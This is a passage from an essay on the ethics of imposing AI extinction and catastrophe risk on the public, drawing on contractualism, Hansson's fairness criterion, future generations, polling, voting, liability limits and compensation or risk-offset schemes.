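Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued that a harm's low probability doesn't in itself weaken the victim's complaint. On that view, almost any activity that will eventually kill someone is hard to justify, including driving. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), instead judges an action by the prospects it gives each person in advance. He imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus and a choice between two vaccines. One would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The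 other would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection. Frick favours the second because it gives every child better prospects, although about 1,000 children would die.

Frick's approach rules out a use that exposes someone to a serious risk without giving anyone else a comparable benefit, but it doesn't clearly rule out the investment model. If complaints are judged in advance and measured in money, each of the nine million can complain of losing $80, while each winner could complain of losing $3,720 if the regulator banned the model. A contractualist who wanted to reject the model would have to argue that well-off people's claim to extra money is weaker than a claim to safety.

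Sven Ove Hansson proposes instead that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from road travel. A person may therefore lose from one activity if they gain enough from others. If the country approved both AI models, the nine million would each lose $80 from one and gain $100 from the other, leaving them $20 ahead. The winners would each be $3,820 ahead. Both groups would gain, as Hansson requires, but such unequal gains may not be fair.

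Hansson's condition is harder to meet across borders. A farmer in a country with no AI industry bears the risk from American and Chinese models but imposes no similar risk on Americans or Chinese people. For the exchange to be fair, the farmer would have to receive some other benefit in return.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future lives. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that this makes it far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. A 1 in a million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) repeats the calculation using Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and gets an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

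Bostrom's 2026 analysis considers only the interests of people who already exist, so it leaves out future people. Elliott Thornley challenges such views in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, arguing that people are required to create others who would have good lives if all else is equal. If this is right, the loss of future people is another reason to avoid extinction, besides the interests of people now alive.

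Carl Shulman and Thornley argue that the value citizens place on their own lives is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without counting future generations. They also warn that giving enormous weight to the future could require sacrifices that voters would never accept. Jones's spending model supports the first point, since its optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP with no weight on future people. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises this to 29.5%.

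In Jones's growth model, giving more weight to the future doesn't always lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, discounting the future less raises it from 30% to 91%, because longer lives permanently increase the number of people alive. This result assumes that mortality would never fall without the dangerous AI. If safer research could achieve the same improvement a century later, waiting would deprive people of it for only a century, a small part of a very long future.

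### What people expect and what they would accept

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of American adults. Another 43% of the adults expected it to harm them. Some experts also worry about who will benefit, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and the concentration of power among its 24 risks.

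Polls provide less evidence of how much risk people would accept. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for tighter rules, and respondents weren't asked what probability of catastrophe they would accept. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those estimates don't show how much risk the researchers would accept.

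Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wouldn't consider an extinction risk below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would probably be extinct.

A public vote would be a more direct way to find out. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He prefers this to requiring each person's consent, as medical researchers must with their volunteers, because that would give everyone a veto. In the earlier example, voters who followed their own interests would reject the investment model by nine to one, unless those who stood to gain agreed to share the gains.

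But a majority can also impose a risk on a minority. If 60% of voters gained from a model and 40% lost, the majority would approve it even if the minority got no compensation. Häggström's global majority would at least include the foreigners whom a national vote leaves out, but no institution exists to hold a global vote.

### Why compensation has to come first

Any compensation for extinction risk has to reach people while they are still exposed to it. A court can order the company responsible for an ordinary accident to pay the victims or their families, but extinction would leave no families, court or company.

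The same problem makes liability a weaker deterrent. Suppose a company could remove either a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people or a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. At $10 million per life, preventing the accident would save the company $10 million in expected damages, while preventing extinction would save it nothing. Even if most people survived a disaster, a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay at most 15% of the $10 trillion in damages for a million deaths.

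Requiring insurance wouldn't make AI companies pay for the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim. An insurer could therefore leave that risk out of its premiums and undercut a more careful competitor. A law could partly correct companies' incentives by imposing extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes.

Paying everyone in advance would be very expensive. At $10 million per life, a 1 in a million yearly risk of extinction costs each person $10, or $80 billion a year for eight billion people. The drug-design model in the earlier example brought benefits of $12 billion a year for a risk of 4 in a million. If the catastrophe were extinction, the developer would owe $320 billion a year. Using lower values for lives in poor countries would reduce the total, but only because poor people would be paid less for the same risk.

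Developers could share their profits instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to benefit. They base this on human rights, the duty to help others, the unfairness of people's prospects depending on where they are born, the shared origins of scientific knowledge and the injustice of global economic rules. Their proposals include publishing research, releasing models openly, giving people free access and providing services through governments.

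Some ways of sharing a dangerous model's benefits are much riskier than others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying, which saved many lives. Unlike a seat belt, a model that can design viruses becomes more dangerous when everyone has it. A developer could share such a model's benefits more safely by running it for hospitals or by paying into a public fund than by offering it as a free download.

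Giving the people who bear the risk a share of the profits can't justify a use of AI that does little good, just as paying research volunteers can't justify a study that does little good. The money also wouldn't help the future people who would never be born if the catastrophe happened.

Offsetting the risk from AI by reducing some other risk would help both present and future people. Jones asks whether governments should tax the processors used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A regulator could likewise require a developer whose model added a 1 in a million chance of extinction to fund work that removed at least 2 in a million. Everyone would then face less danger than before, whether or not they used the model. To enforce this, the regulator would have to measure both changes in risk and make sure that the work wouldn't have happened anyway.
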